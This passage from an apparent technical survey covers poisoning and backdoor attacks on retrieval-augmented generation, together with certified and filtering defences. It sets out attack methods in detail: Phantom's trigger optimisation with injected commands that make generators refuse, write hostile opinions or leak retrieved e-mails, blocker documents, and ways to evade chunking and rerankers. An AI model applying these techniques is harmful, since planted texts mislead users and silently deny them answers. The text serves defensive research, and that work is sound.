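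*DenialRAG* offers the explanation that a stronger model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training. CorruptRAG-AK presents the correct answer as out of date, and a model can't rule that out from memory. This fits the results for GPT-5.5, but the experiments don't test it directly. In any case, a success rate measured on one generator is weak evidence of the rate on another, and the best attack on one model may be mediocre on another.

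When the planted passage was always retrieved, moving it from first to last place left DenialRAG's success rate between 89 and 95 per cent on the two generators tested. Adding up to 19 clean passages never pushed the rate below 83 per cent. A reranker therefore has to remove the planted passage to be of much use, since moving it down the list is unlikely to help.

Chunking would probably make DenialRAG less effective. Its passages run to as many as 100 words and combine a false claim with a rejection of the true one, so a chunk boundary could separate the two. When the researchers left out the rejection, the average success rate on Natural Questions over four generators fell from 79 to 59 per cent. The lower figure is a rough estimate of how well a fragment with only the false claim might do if the system still retrieved it.

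### Obstacle or defence

Designers of image classifiers once tried to defend them by randomly transforming each input before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how to attack such defences with expectation over transformation. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), this attack reduces the defended model's accuracy on attacked inputs to 0 per cent.

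Chunking and reranking seem to offer similar protection. Both stop many attackers who ignore them, but CRCP and Confundo kept most of their success by preparing for them. Late chunking had the largest effect on a prepared attack. In this method, the embedding model processes the whole document before the system divides it, so each chunk's embedding reflects the surrounding text. With chunks of 128 characters, late chunking held CRCP's success rate to 70 to 74 per cent on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, compared with 80 to 85 per cent when the system embedded each chunk separately. This reduction is useful but far from sufficient as a defence on its own, and an operator would also need to know how such small chunks affect ordinary answers.

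An operator who tests a chunked and reranked system with PoisonedRAG's original texts may measure a low success rate and wrongly conclude that the system is safe, which is the false sense of security that Hu, Jiang and colleagues warn about. An attacker may not need elaborate optimisation to do better. A sentence saying that the bridge opened in 1948 takes up about 30 characters, so few chunk boundaries would cut it, and a reranker would probably rank it highly because it answers the question.

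## Planted texts that wait for a trigger or block an answer

PoisonedRAG and its successors plant a false answer to a question the attacker chose in advance. Other planted texts correspond to two classical attacks. Some affect any question that contains a particular word, as a backdoor does, and others stop the system from answering, as an availability attack does.

### The classical versions

In a classical backdoor, the attacker adds training examples that tie a trigger to an output. The earlier spam filter gives a message containing "prize" and "click" 5 points and blocks it. If an attacker adds spam containing "marzipan" to the training data and labels it legitimate, the retrained filter might subtract 5 points for that word. A message with all three words then scores 0 and gets through, while the filter treats ordinary mail as before. The backdoor in this example is a single learned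 weight, though in a neural network it may involve many.

An availability attack, such as the 2008 attack on a Bayesian spam filter, makes a system useless rather than making it produce a wrong output the attacker chose. Such attacks usually harm everyone who uses the model, but in a RAG system an attacker can block the answer to a single question without affecting other answers.

### Phantom: a backdoor without training

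*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the effect of a backdoor with one planted passage. The trigger is a word or name that people are likely to use anyway, such as a brand. In the main version, the attacker has white-box access to the retriever and the generator but doesn't need to know what else is in the corpus. The corpus may be the files on the victim's computer, in which case the attacker could deliver the passage as an e-mail attachment.

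The retriever should return the passage when a question contains the trigger and not otherwise. Chaudhari and colleagues take $n$ questions $q_j$, append the trigger $t$ to each, and use HotFlip to search for a passage $p$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\, s(q_j, p) - s(q_j \Vert t,\; p) \,\big]$$

The first term lowers the passage's score on questions without the trigger, and the second raises it on questions with the trigger. The search is necessary because a passage that only repeated the trigger never reached the top-$k$.

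If the score is a dot product, the expression simplifies much as Zhong and colleagues' objective did:

$$-\, f_D(p) \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\, f_Q(q_j \Vert t) - f_Q(q_j) \,\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the average shift that the trigger causes in a question's embedding. The attacker looks for a text whose embedding points in that direction. The retriever already responds to the trigger, as to any word, so the attacker doesn't have to train it. The similarity score plays the role that the learned weight for "marzipan" played in the spam filter.

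We need a third dimension to show this in the bridge example. Suppose the trigger is a construction company's name, and adding it to the question about the opening year changes the question's embedding from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(0.95, 0, 0.31)$. The table gives the dot products.

| Text | Embedding | Score without the trigger | Score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
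| Passage B | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Planted text, length 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Planted text, length 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The longer planted text ranks last without the trigger and first with it. It would also rank first for a question about the restoration or any other topic if the trigger shifted that question in the same way.

After the retriever returns the passage, the rest of the passage's text acts on the generator. This text contains a command and, for generators that do not follow the command alone, a string optimised to overcome their safety training. Phantom therefore combines a backdoor in retrieval with indirect prompt injection in generation.

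One of the commands tells the generator to refuse to answer. The table shows how often four generators refused questions containing the trigger, before and after the attack. Each figure is an average over three runs with 25 MS MARCO questions and Contriever as the retriever.

| Trigger | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iphone | 52% → 93% | 49% → 80% | 13% → 88% | 7% → 75% |
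| netflix | 51% → 87% | 57% → 85% | 33% → 97% | 12% → 93% |
| spotify | 51% → 92% | 57% → 67% | 16% → 100% | 19% → 81% |

The Gemma models refused about half of the questions without any attack, so their refusal rates under attack overstate the effect of the planted text. With the trigger "spotify", the attack raised Gemma-7B's refusal rate by only about 10 percentage points. The evidence is clearer for a second command, which told the generator to write a hostile opinion of the brand or person named in the trigger. No generator did this before the attack, and all four did it for 80 to 96 per cent of questions afterwards. Commands that conflict more directly with safety training worked less well. One generator produced insults for 52 per cent of questions, and another produced threats for 28 per cent.

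Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from a user's own files, without knowing which retriever it used. One trigger made ChatRTX give a hostile opinion, and another made it print the e-mails it had retrieved. These demonstrations don't measure how often the attack succeeds, but they show that it doesn't always need white-box access.

### TrojanRAG: a retriever with a backdoor

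*TrojanRAG* (2024) is closer to the classical attack because the attacker trains the retriever. As Tran and colleagues describe it, the compromised retriever returns the attacker's texts when a question contains the trigger and works normally otherwise. Training can create the association between the trigger and those texts, so the attacker no longer depends on how an unmodified retriever responds to a word.

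| | Classical backdoor | TrojanRAG | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the trigger takes effect | The classifier's weights | The retriever's weights | The planted text's embedding |
| What the attacker must control | Training data | The retriever's training and some of the corpus | Some of the corpus |
| Repair | Retrain or replace the model | Replace the retriever and delete the texts | Delete the text |

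Deleting the planted texts would not be enough against TrojanRAG, because the attacker could plant new ones for the same modified retriever. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think attacks that modify the retriever are often unrealistic, especially when the operator uses a closed or publicly trusted model. That seems right for well-known retrievers, but less so when an operator downloads a fine-tuned version from a stranger.

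Tran and colleagues also describe BALD, an attack that fine-tunes the generator instead. Its trigger is in a retrieved passage, so the user's question can be ordinary.

### Why Phantom scored zero in a benchmark

RAG Security Bench, by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, includes three trigger attacks meant to make the system refuse. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded 99 per cent of the time, BadRAG 35 per cent and Phantom 0 per cent. BadRAG resembles Phantom, but it uses a different formula to separate questions with the trigger from those without it, and its planted text is designed to set off the generator's safety training.

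Phantom failed because none of its texts ranked among the top five retrieved. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues switched the benchmark from cosine similarity to the dot product, Phantom's success rate rose to 97 per cent on all three datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO), and BadRAG's rose to between 72 and 81 per cent. The researchers conclude that both attacks are fragile under cosine similarity.

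The bridge example suggests a reason. The planted text whose vector has length three ranked first only because of that length. By cosine similarity, it scores 0.31 with the trigger, well below passage B. Phantom's objective rewards a large gap between a text's scores with and without the trigger, but doesn't require the higher score to exceed any clean passage's score.

Under cosine similarity, the planted text must also be close to the question itself. A text at $(0.50, 0, 0.87)$ would score 0.50 without the trigger and 0.74 with it, so it would take second place only when the trigger is present. For a question about the restoration with the same trigger, $(0, 0.95, 0.31)$, it would score only 0.27. An attacker might therefore still find a trigger that works for questions on one subject, but a trigger for all questions looks much harder. The zero is a result for Phantom's method and doesn't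 rule out other trigger attacks on systems that use cosine similarity.

AgentPoison avoids the problem by optimising the trigger as well. Its trigger can be a string that moves a question's embedding much further than a brand name would, and the planted text contains the same string. But, as with optimised prefixes, someone has to put that string into the question, and under the benchmark's assumptions attackers can't alter users' questions. The 99 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about people who ask their own questions. Chen and colleagues designed AgentPoison for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks, and text from outside may reach an agent's query more easily.

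Rewording the questions lowered AgentPoison's success rate from 99 to 48 per cent, presumably because it damaged the trigger string. Oddly, the same defence raised Phantom's rate from 0 to 30 per cent. Many of the refusals counted as successes may have been unrelated to the attack. Adding a trigger often made even the clean system say it didn't know. The researchers had excluded questions where this happened, but rewording could have caused the same problem in the questions that remained.

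### One text that blocks one question

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) shows how to keep a RAG system from answering chosen questions by planting one text, called a blocker document, for each question. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of automated summaries, and someone with a criminal record might use one to hide that record.

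The attacker can add a document, edit it repeatedly and ask the system questions. The attacker can't see the other documents, the parameters of either model or the number of passages retrieved. However, the attacker must know the exact wording of the target question, which is realistic for standard questionnaires but less so for free conversation.

A blocker begins with the question itself, which nearly guarantees retrieval. The retriever returned more than 97 per cent of blockers for their own questions and none for any other question. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways to produce the second part. It can be an overt instruction to refuse, a text that another language model writes for the purpose, or the result of an automated search. The search looks for the text $b$ that maximises

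$$\mathrm{sim}\big(E(G(q,\, R(q;\, D \cup \{q \Vert b\}))),\; E(r)\big)$$

where $r$ is a typical refusal and $E$ is any embedding model the attacker has to hand. The attacker changes one token at a time, reads the system's answer and keeps the change that brings it closest to a refusal. No gradients are necessary.

The tests covered six open models and used 100 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The system retrieved five passages, so four were still clean. Of the questions that the clean system had answered, texts produced by the search blocked 28 to 73 per cent, depending on the model, the retriever and the type of refusal. Overt instructions varied more, blocking about 5 to 90 per cent, and texts written by another language model blocked 1 to 53 per cent.

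The search took 160 rounds on average, with 32 candidates in each, so a single blocker required about 5,000 queries, each after a change to the corpus. An operator who limited queries or updated the index only once a day would make the search very slow.

The blockers were also specific to the generator and question wording they were optimised for. On a different small model, they blocked at most 19 per cent of questions, and on larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o, at most 13 per cent. When the researchers reworded the questions, the retriever still returned most of the blockers in nearly every test, but they blocked only 2 to 16 per cent of the questions. Rewording weakened PoisonedRAG's readable false claims much less.

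Safety training may make blocking easier. Llama-2-7B was the most vulnerable of the six models, yet an established benchmark ranked it the most trustworthy of the three models compared. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a model trained to avoid unsafe answers is easier to push into refusing. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but the mechanism is plausible because some blockers are designed to trigger a refusal on safety grounds.

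In RAG Security Bench, the same three methods succeeded on Natural Questions for 85 per cent of questions (instructions), 87 per cent (texts written by a language model) and 59 per cent (search). The second method had been the weakest in the original study. It most likely improved because the benchmark seems to have planted five texts per question instead of one, as with CorruptRAG. On average, the planted texts made up about four of the five retrieved texts, which left the generator little else to answer from. When the researchers added five correct texts per question, none of the three methods succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time.

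### A refusal and a wrong answer

Formally, blocking is corpus poisoning in which the attacker's answer $a^*$ is a refusal. For users and defenders, though, a refusal is very different from a false statement.

Shafran and colleagues argue that refusals are stealthier than wrong answers, because nobody can check a refusal against the facts and language models often decline to answer for innocent reasons. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, argue that refusals are conspicuous and easy to detect. I think both are right, because a user notices a refusal at once but can't tell whether an attack caused it. A user may act on a wrong answer without noticing the error, whereas a refusal gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Still, an attacker who wants to hide a bad review may be satisfied if most users don't bother to look.

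Operators can detect refusals more easily than wrong answers, because software can count refusals without knowing the correct answers. Software can also repeat a refused question, leaving out a different retrieved passage each time. If the system answers when one passage is missing, that passage is worth inspecting. This would work best against a single blocking passage, since removing one of several might change nothing. The same procedure could expose a planted falsehood, but a fluent wrong answer gives the operator no reason to run it.

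Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues designed their attack, DEJA, to remove that signal. One planted text per question leads the generator to write a fluent answer that discusses the subject but gives no definite conclusion, for example by citing invented disagreements between sources. The attack refines the text using a language model's rating of how useful the resulting answer is. It produced such answers for more than 79 per cent of questions and open refusals for less than 15 per cent. A language model seems to have judged the answers both during refinement and in the final evaluation, so human readers might find some of them more useful than the figures imply. Still, an operator who counted only refusals would miss most of these failures, and users would probably blame gaps in the corpus.

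Open refusals are also easier to prevent than false answers. RAG Security Bench tested two defences, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, that let the generator use its own knowledge when the retrieved passages seem unhelpful or unreliable. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Blocking by instruction | Blocking by language-model text | Blocking by search |
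|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 85% | 87% | 59% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

A blocker supplies no answer, so the generator can still answer from memory, whereas a false claim supplies an answer that the generator may accept. But these questions are about public facts, many of which GPT-4o-mini probably learned in training. The defence would probably help much less with questions about a company's customer complaints, which the generator can't answer from memory.

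### Defences when no weights have changed

Three classical defences against backdoors examine or alter the model. Trigger inversion searches for a small addition that pushes almost any input towards the same output. In the spam filter, it would find "marzipan". Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to serve only the backdoor, much as the filter's owner could set the weight for "marzipan" to zero. Retraining on clean data replaces the affected weights.

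Pruning has nothing to remove when the attack is Phantom or a blocker document, because both models are as their developers released them. Retraining the retriever might happen to disrupt Phantom, since texts optimised for one retriever rarely work on another. Retraining would do little against a blocker that begins with the question, and in either case the planted text would stay in the corpus. All three defences remain relevant to TrojanRAG, which changes the retriever's weights.

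An operator could try to apply trigger inversion to the corpus by looking for texts whose rank jumps when a certain word appears in a question, but legitimate texts behave this way too. A page about Netflix should rank highly when a question mentions Netflix, whereas a spam filter has no good reason to trust every message that contains a particular word. A better warning sign would be a text that ranks highly for every question containing the word, whatever its topic. An operator could test for this with common brand names, but couldn't try every possible trigger.

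The main substitute for repairing the model is controlling the corpus. Chaudhari and colleagues propose access control, integrity checks on retrieved documents and provenance tracking. They warn that someone would have to run the document-signing infrastructure, and that stricter rules for admitting documents leave the system with fewer to retrieve.

Planted texts are harder to find when the attacker has no fixed list of target questions. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack papers study attacks aimed at aggregate effects, such as changing the answers to unknown future questions or extracting unknown records, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks. A defence that performs well on 100 known target questions may therefore never have been tested against a trigger.

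## RobustRAG: a proof against a few corrupted passages

A defence that has withstood every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, whatever the attacker writes. In most proofs for RAG, the limit is the number of retrieved passages the attacker controls.

### Two certificates for classifiers

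Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. A hash of each example decides which part it belongs to, so an attacker who adds an example can't move the others. One added or deleted example therefore affects one classifier and changes at most one vote. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is safe against $\rho$ added or deleted examples whenever

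$$\rho < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

The division by two is there because a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that are much harder to classify, they certified at least half against nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this kind of defence is within a constant factor of the best possible if the paper's conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

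PatchGuard, a 2021 defence for images, deals with evasion attacks in which the attacker can fill one small patch of the image with anything. It uses a network with small receptive fields, so each local feature depends on only a small part of the image. The patch can then corrupt only the features whose receptive fields overlap it, and PatchGuard masks suspicious features before combining the rest.

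Both methods confine the attacker to a few parts of the calculation and combine the parts so that a few bad ones can't determine the outcome. This approach suits RAG well because the evidence already arrives in separate passages.

### A vote among ten passages

RobustRAG, the defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, has the generator answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then aggregates the answers. It requires no training because the same generator reads every passage. A planted passage can't affect how the generator reads the others. This removes much of the advantage of attacks such as CorruptRAG, which plants texts written to discredit a correct passage retrieved with them.

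Suppose the corpus now holds many pages about the bridge, and the system retrieves ten passages. Each passage counts as one vote for 1931 or 1948, and the attacker can corrupt at most two passages.

| Votes before the attack (1931 to 1948) | Margin | Worst case after the attack | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 6 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 7 to 3 | 4 | 5 to 5 | No |

With $k'$ corrupted passages, the answer is safe if

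$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k'$$

so the margin must exceed twice the number corrupted, as in Levine and Feizi's vote among classifiers. Passages that don't answer the question make this harder. If five passages say 1931 and the other five say nothing relevant, the worst case is 3 to 2 and the answer is safe. With only four passages for 1931, the attacker can force a 2 to 2 tie.

An operator can also apply this rule to a system that may already be under attack. The argument holds in reverse too, so if the observed margin exceeds $2k'$, the clean passages would have produced the same winner.

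RobustRAG's own certificate for planted texts uses a slightly different rule. Each planted text pushes out the lowest-ranked clean passage, so $k'$ planted texts leave the top $k - k'$ clean passages in place. The certificate counts votes among those passages only and requires a margin greater than $k'$. This rule can certify some answers that the doubled margin can't. In the 7 to 3 case, suppose the two lowest-ranked passages both voted for 1948. The other eight are split 7 to 1, so two planted texts can at worst make the vote 7 to 3. An attacker who can rewrite any of the ten passages would change two of the votes for 1931 instead, and the doubled margin covers that case.

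### From votes to written answers

Counting votes is easy for multiple-choice questions, but a generator may write "1931" for one passage and "It opened in 1931" for another. RobustRAG has two ways to aggregate such answers.

The keyword method extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't help the attacker. The system keeps the keywords whose count is at least

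$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings (0.2 and 3 for short answers). The generator then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone, without seeing any passage. If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is 2, and a single planted passage can't get "1948" onto the list unless a clean one also mentions it.

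To certify an answer, the procedure sorts the keywords from the clean passages into those that always survive, those that never do, and those whose survival depends on the attacker. It tries every combination of keywords from the third group, generates an answer for each combination and records the worst answer. If there are too many combinations to try, it counts the question as not certified.

There may be a gap in this procedure. If only five passages produce an answer and one of them is planted, the threshold falls to 1, so any keyword the attacker chooses will survive. The published pseudocode covers only keywords that occur in answers from clean passages and seems to omit this case, though the code behind the results may handle it.

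The other method works while the generator is writing. For each new token, the system computes the generator's next-token probabilities from each passage separately and adds them up. One passage can contribute at most 1 to any token's total, so $k'$ planted passages can raise a rival token by at most $k'$. Let $A$ and $B$ be the totals of the two leading tokens according to the clean passages. For short answers, the certificate requires

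$$A - B > k'$$

at every token. For longer texts, the system uses the token it would have predicted without any passages whenever the lead is small. Planted text can't alter that prediction, but the prediction doesn't benefit from the retrieved evidence either.

### Certified and observed accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the procedure shows that every answer the attacker could cause is correct. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages from Google Search, one of which the attacker may plant. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news. Each test used 100 questions, and the undefended system's certified accuracy is zero in every test.

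| Questions and aggregation | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, votes | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

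Nearly all the correct multiple-choice answers come with a proof, but only about half to two-thirds of the correct short answers do, which means much of the guarantee is lost in handling free text.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and real attacks may do much less damage. With Mistral-7B and keywords, RobustRAG had a certified accuracy of 26 per cent on Natural Questions, but it answered 64 per cent of questions correctly when one of the ten passages was a PoisonedRAG text. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between those figures. The PoisonedRAG text produced the attacker's answer for 12 per cent of questions, compared with 37 per cent without the defence.

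The guarantee weakens as the attacker gains power. For multiple-choice questions with Mistral-7B, certified accuracy stayed above 50 per cent with three planted passages out of ten. Certified accuracy fell from 71 to 59 per cent if the attacker could rewrite one retrieved passage instead of adding one. On Natural Questions, the same change cut the probability method's certified accuracy from 29 to 13 per cent.

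Without an attack, RobustRAG usually lowers accuracy on short factual questions only slightly, but with GPT-3.5 and keywords, accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 65 to 56 per cent. The average score for written biographies fell from 77 to 59 out of 100, presumably because a list of keywords omits much of what a biography needs. Reading passages in small groups can recover some accuracy, but it reduces the number of votes and lets one planted passage spoil a whole group.

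In the original tests, RobustRAG was 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than an undefended system. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measured a larger difference, about 3.2 seconds per Natural Questions query compared with 0.5.

### Where the guarantee ends

In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, planted texts made up almost all of the top five retrieved passages, so the attacker would nearly always win a vote among them. RobustRAG acknowledges this limit and notes that even people couldn't answer correctly from such evidence alone. In its tests with ten passages, certified accuracy fell to zero once five were corrupted.

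The certificate does fit a poison budget stated as a count. If each planted text becomes one passage, an attacker who can plant at most one text per question can get at most one planted passage to the generator, however well it is optimised. But a long planted document may produce several chunks that all rank highly, and each chunk would get a vote. An operator who wants to limit the number of corrupted documents would have to give all chunks from one document a single vote, and an attacker with several documents or websites would still get several votes.

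Voting also needs several clean passages that each answer the question on their own. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, consider this unrealistic for most systems. The shortage of supporting passages in ordinary Natural Questions searches suggests they are right about many Wikipedia-based systems. Web search may do better because many sites repeat the same fact.

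Questions that depend on several passages together are even harder. If someone asks whether the bridge is older than the town's railway station, one passage may date the bridge and another the station. Neither passage answers the question alone, so the model responds "I don't know" to each, and the system has nothing to aggregate. The RobustRAG paper tests only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggests splitting more complex ones into parts.

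On HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, Quan and colleagues found that without any attack, RobustRAG was 16 to 21 percentage points less accurate than an undefended system, depending on the generator. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, found a loss of 11 points with one generator but a gain of 2 with another. Accuracy does not always fall, perhaps because generators can sometimes fill in a missing fact from memory.

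Finally, the proof covers how the answer depends on the passages, not whether the passages are true. If eight of ten honest websites have copied the same wrong opening year, the vote for that year is as safe from two planted texts as a vote for the correct year would be. The published certified accuracies exclude such cases because the researchers checked the answers against a reference answer, which an operator answering a new question doesn't have.

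### Four successors

Later defences, whose proofs differ in what they cover, try to keep more of the evidence or to act before the generator does. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest group of passages that agree, giving preference to reliable ones. RAGPart, from December 2025, changes how the retriever scores documents. PRA-RAG, from July 2026, combines embeddings, and RAGSentinel, from August 2026, uses a separate model to identify and remove passages that look unlike the rest.

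| Defence | What the proof covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The final answer | Few corrupted passages, and enough clean ones that each suffice alone |
| ReliabilityRAG | Only clean passages reach the generator, with high probability | At most a fifth of many passages corrupted, and contradictions detected with few errors |
| RAGPart | Nothing when the retriever returns several documents | The attacker affects only a few fragments of a document |
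| PRA-RAG | How far an attack can move the combined embedding | Most groups of passages contain no planted text |
| RAGSentinel | Only clean passages reach the generator | Planted passages are a minority and lie far from a tight group of clean ones |

### Contradictions and reliability

ReliabilityRAG begins like RobustRAG, with one answer per passage. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system builds a graph in which each passage is a point and each contradiction is a line, then searches for the largest set of points with no lines between them. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked passages. The generator then receives the chosen passages together, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords would.

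If the contradiction model never made a mistake, this would select exactly the clean passages whenever they were a majority. The theorem for imperfect models is weaker because it assumes the attacker corrupts at most a fifth of the passages, and the probability of selecting a planted passage approaches zero only as the number of passages grows.

The theorem also requires the rate at which the model wrongly labels two clean answers as contradictory to be below $\mu/m$, where $m$ is the number of clean passages and $\mu$ is a constant below one half. With eight clean passages out of ten, the limit is about 6 per cent, and with 16 out of 20 it is about 3 per cent. More passages strengthen the conclusion but make this condition harder to meet. The model that Shen and colleagues use is about 91 per cent accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70 per cent accurate on a deliberately difficult one.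 These accuracies were measured on a different task, so the condition may still hold, but they give little reason to expect a comfortable margin.

The proof also assumes that a planted passage leads to an answer that contradicts the clean ones. This assumption is reasonable for a false opening year, but less clearly so for attacks that make a system refuse or answer vaguely, since "the sources are inconclusive" may not count as a contradiction of "1931".

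ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG share three authors but treat ranking differently. RobustRAG doesn't rely on a passage's rank because attackers can manipulate it. ReliabilityRAG argues that high positions are harder to corrupt because web search developers have spent more than two decades countering such manipulation. Both views can be right, because this argument concerns web search, while a planted text easily reached first place in the embedding-based systems described earlier. Operators of those systems would need to find another measure of reliability.

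### Voting inside the retriever

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in different combinations. It runs the retriever once for each combination and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists. An optimised string in one fragment should have less influence on the document's score.

The method resembles Levine and Feizi's, but the proof for that method doesn't carry over, as Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three combinations each return two documents, ranking a different clean document first and the same planted document second. The planted document appears three times and each clean one only once, so the planted document wins without ever ranking first. Returning one document per combination would restore the guarantee but lose much useful evidence.

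The assumption about fragments also fits corpus poisoning poorly. An attacker who adds a tuned string to an existing document may affect only one fragment, but an attacker who writes the whole document controls all of them. RAGMask, the companion method, hides short stretches of a document in turn and deletes any whose absence sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question. It comes with no proof, and a stretch that names the bridge might contribute just as much to the similarity of an honest passage.

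### Proofs about embeddings

PRA-RAG forms every possible group of $n$ passages from the $K$ retrieved and represents each group by its embeddings. It finds the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of all groups, then averages the embeddings of the passages in that central group. With $\varepsilon$ planted passages, clean groups are a majority if

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

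This condition is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. In the main experiments, $K = 8$ and $n = 3$, which gives 56 groups. One planted passage leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20, fewer than half. Tan and colleagues report a 20 per cent poisoning rate for these experiments, which would be 1.6 of the eight passages. If they rounded up to two, the proof doesn't apply to these experiments.

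Even when it applies, the proof only limits the angle by which an attack can shift the combined embedding. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under PoisonedRAG was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. In the bridge example, the question about the opening year and the passage about the restoration are only 53 degrees apart. Angles in a real embedding space aren't directly comparable to those in the example, but a limit that wide doesn't rule out a change of subject, and a change of year is even harder to rule out. The paper also initially says that it needs no geometric separation between clean and planted passages, but later relies on such a separation to argue that the centre stays among the clean groups.

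In the experiments, PRA-RAG reduced attack success more than the proof suggests. With Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG succeeded against PRA-RAG on 1 per cent of Natural Questions and 3 per cent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 9 and 24 per cent against RobustRAG. But during the attack, PRA-RAG answered 37 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 56 per cent. An operator who cares about correct answers might prefer RobustRAG for HotpotQA questions.

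RAGSentinel gives a separate language or embedding model the question alone, then the question with each passage, and measures how each passage shifts the model's internal state. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the centre of the resulting vectors with the geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of outliers can't move far. It passes at most half of the passages to the generator, chosen from those whose vectors best match this centre and their neighbours.

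The theorem guarantees that all of these passages are clean, but its conditions are demanding. If one of ten passages is planted, subtracting the average leaves the centre of the clean passages at a tenth of its original distance from the planted one, measured from the origin. The theorem requires this tenth to exceed 1.25 times the largest distance between any two clean passages, so the planted passage must be more than 12.5 times that largest distance from the clean centre. An operator can't check this for a live question without already knowing which passages are planted.

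The measured results are good, whether or not the conditions hold. With Llama-3.1-8B and one planted passage out of ten, RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 38 to 3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for RobustRAG. Without an attack, however, accuracy fell from 78 to 71 per cent on Natural Questions and from 76 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA. With four or more planted passages, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one, even though four out of ten is a minority.

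RAGSentinel also depends on secrecy, whereas RobustRAG's certificate holds even if the attacker knows every model, setting and document in the system. When Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew how RAGSentinel worked, the attacks succeeded only slightly more often, but those attackers couldn't query the separate model. By default that model is BGE-M3, which anyone can download, so an attacker who guessed this could test planted texts against it in advance.

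## Filters that look for planted texts, and attackers who know them

RobustRAG's certificate holds regardless of what the attacker writes, but most defences have no such proof. They try to recognise planted texts among the retrieved passages and remove them, which works only if planted texts differ measurably from legitimate ones. Researchers find such differences by studying known attacks, and an attacker who learns what a filter measures can try to write texts that lack these differences.

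Researchers who defended image classifiers had the same problem. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the evaluations of most proposed defences soon turned out to be incorrect or incomplete. Existing attacks were designed for existing defences, so they may fail against a new defence even if it is weak. The paper calls tests against attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility". Designers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and then try to break it themselves. Random testing can't replace this, because an attacker searches for the inputs that make a system fail. A system that fails on one input in a billion would pass a million random tests about 99.9 per cent of the time.

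### What the filters measure

| Filter | What it measures | Trace it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | How poorly a language model predicts the text | Unnatural wording left by token-by-token optimisation |
| ProGRank | How a passage's retrieval score responds to small random changes | A high score that depends on a few tokens |
| RevPRAG | The generator's internal activations | An unusual internal state when the generator uses a planted text |
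| TrustRAG | Clusters of similar passages, and conflicts with the generator's own knowledge | Several planted texts that make the same claim |

As Rando and colleagues pointed out, attacks of this kind have no perturbation bound, so the attacker can change everything these filters measure, as long as the text is still retrieved and conveys the false claim.

The perplexity of a text with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

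$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

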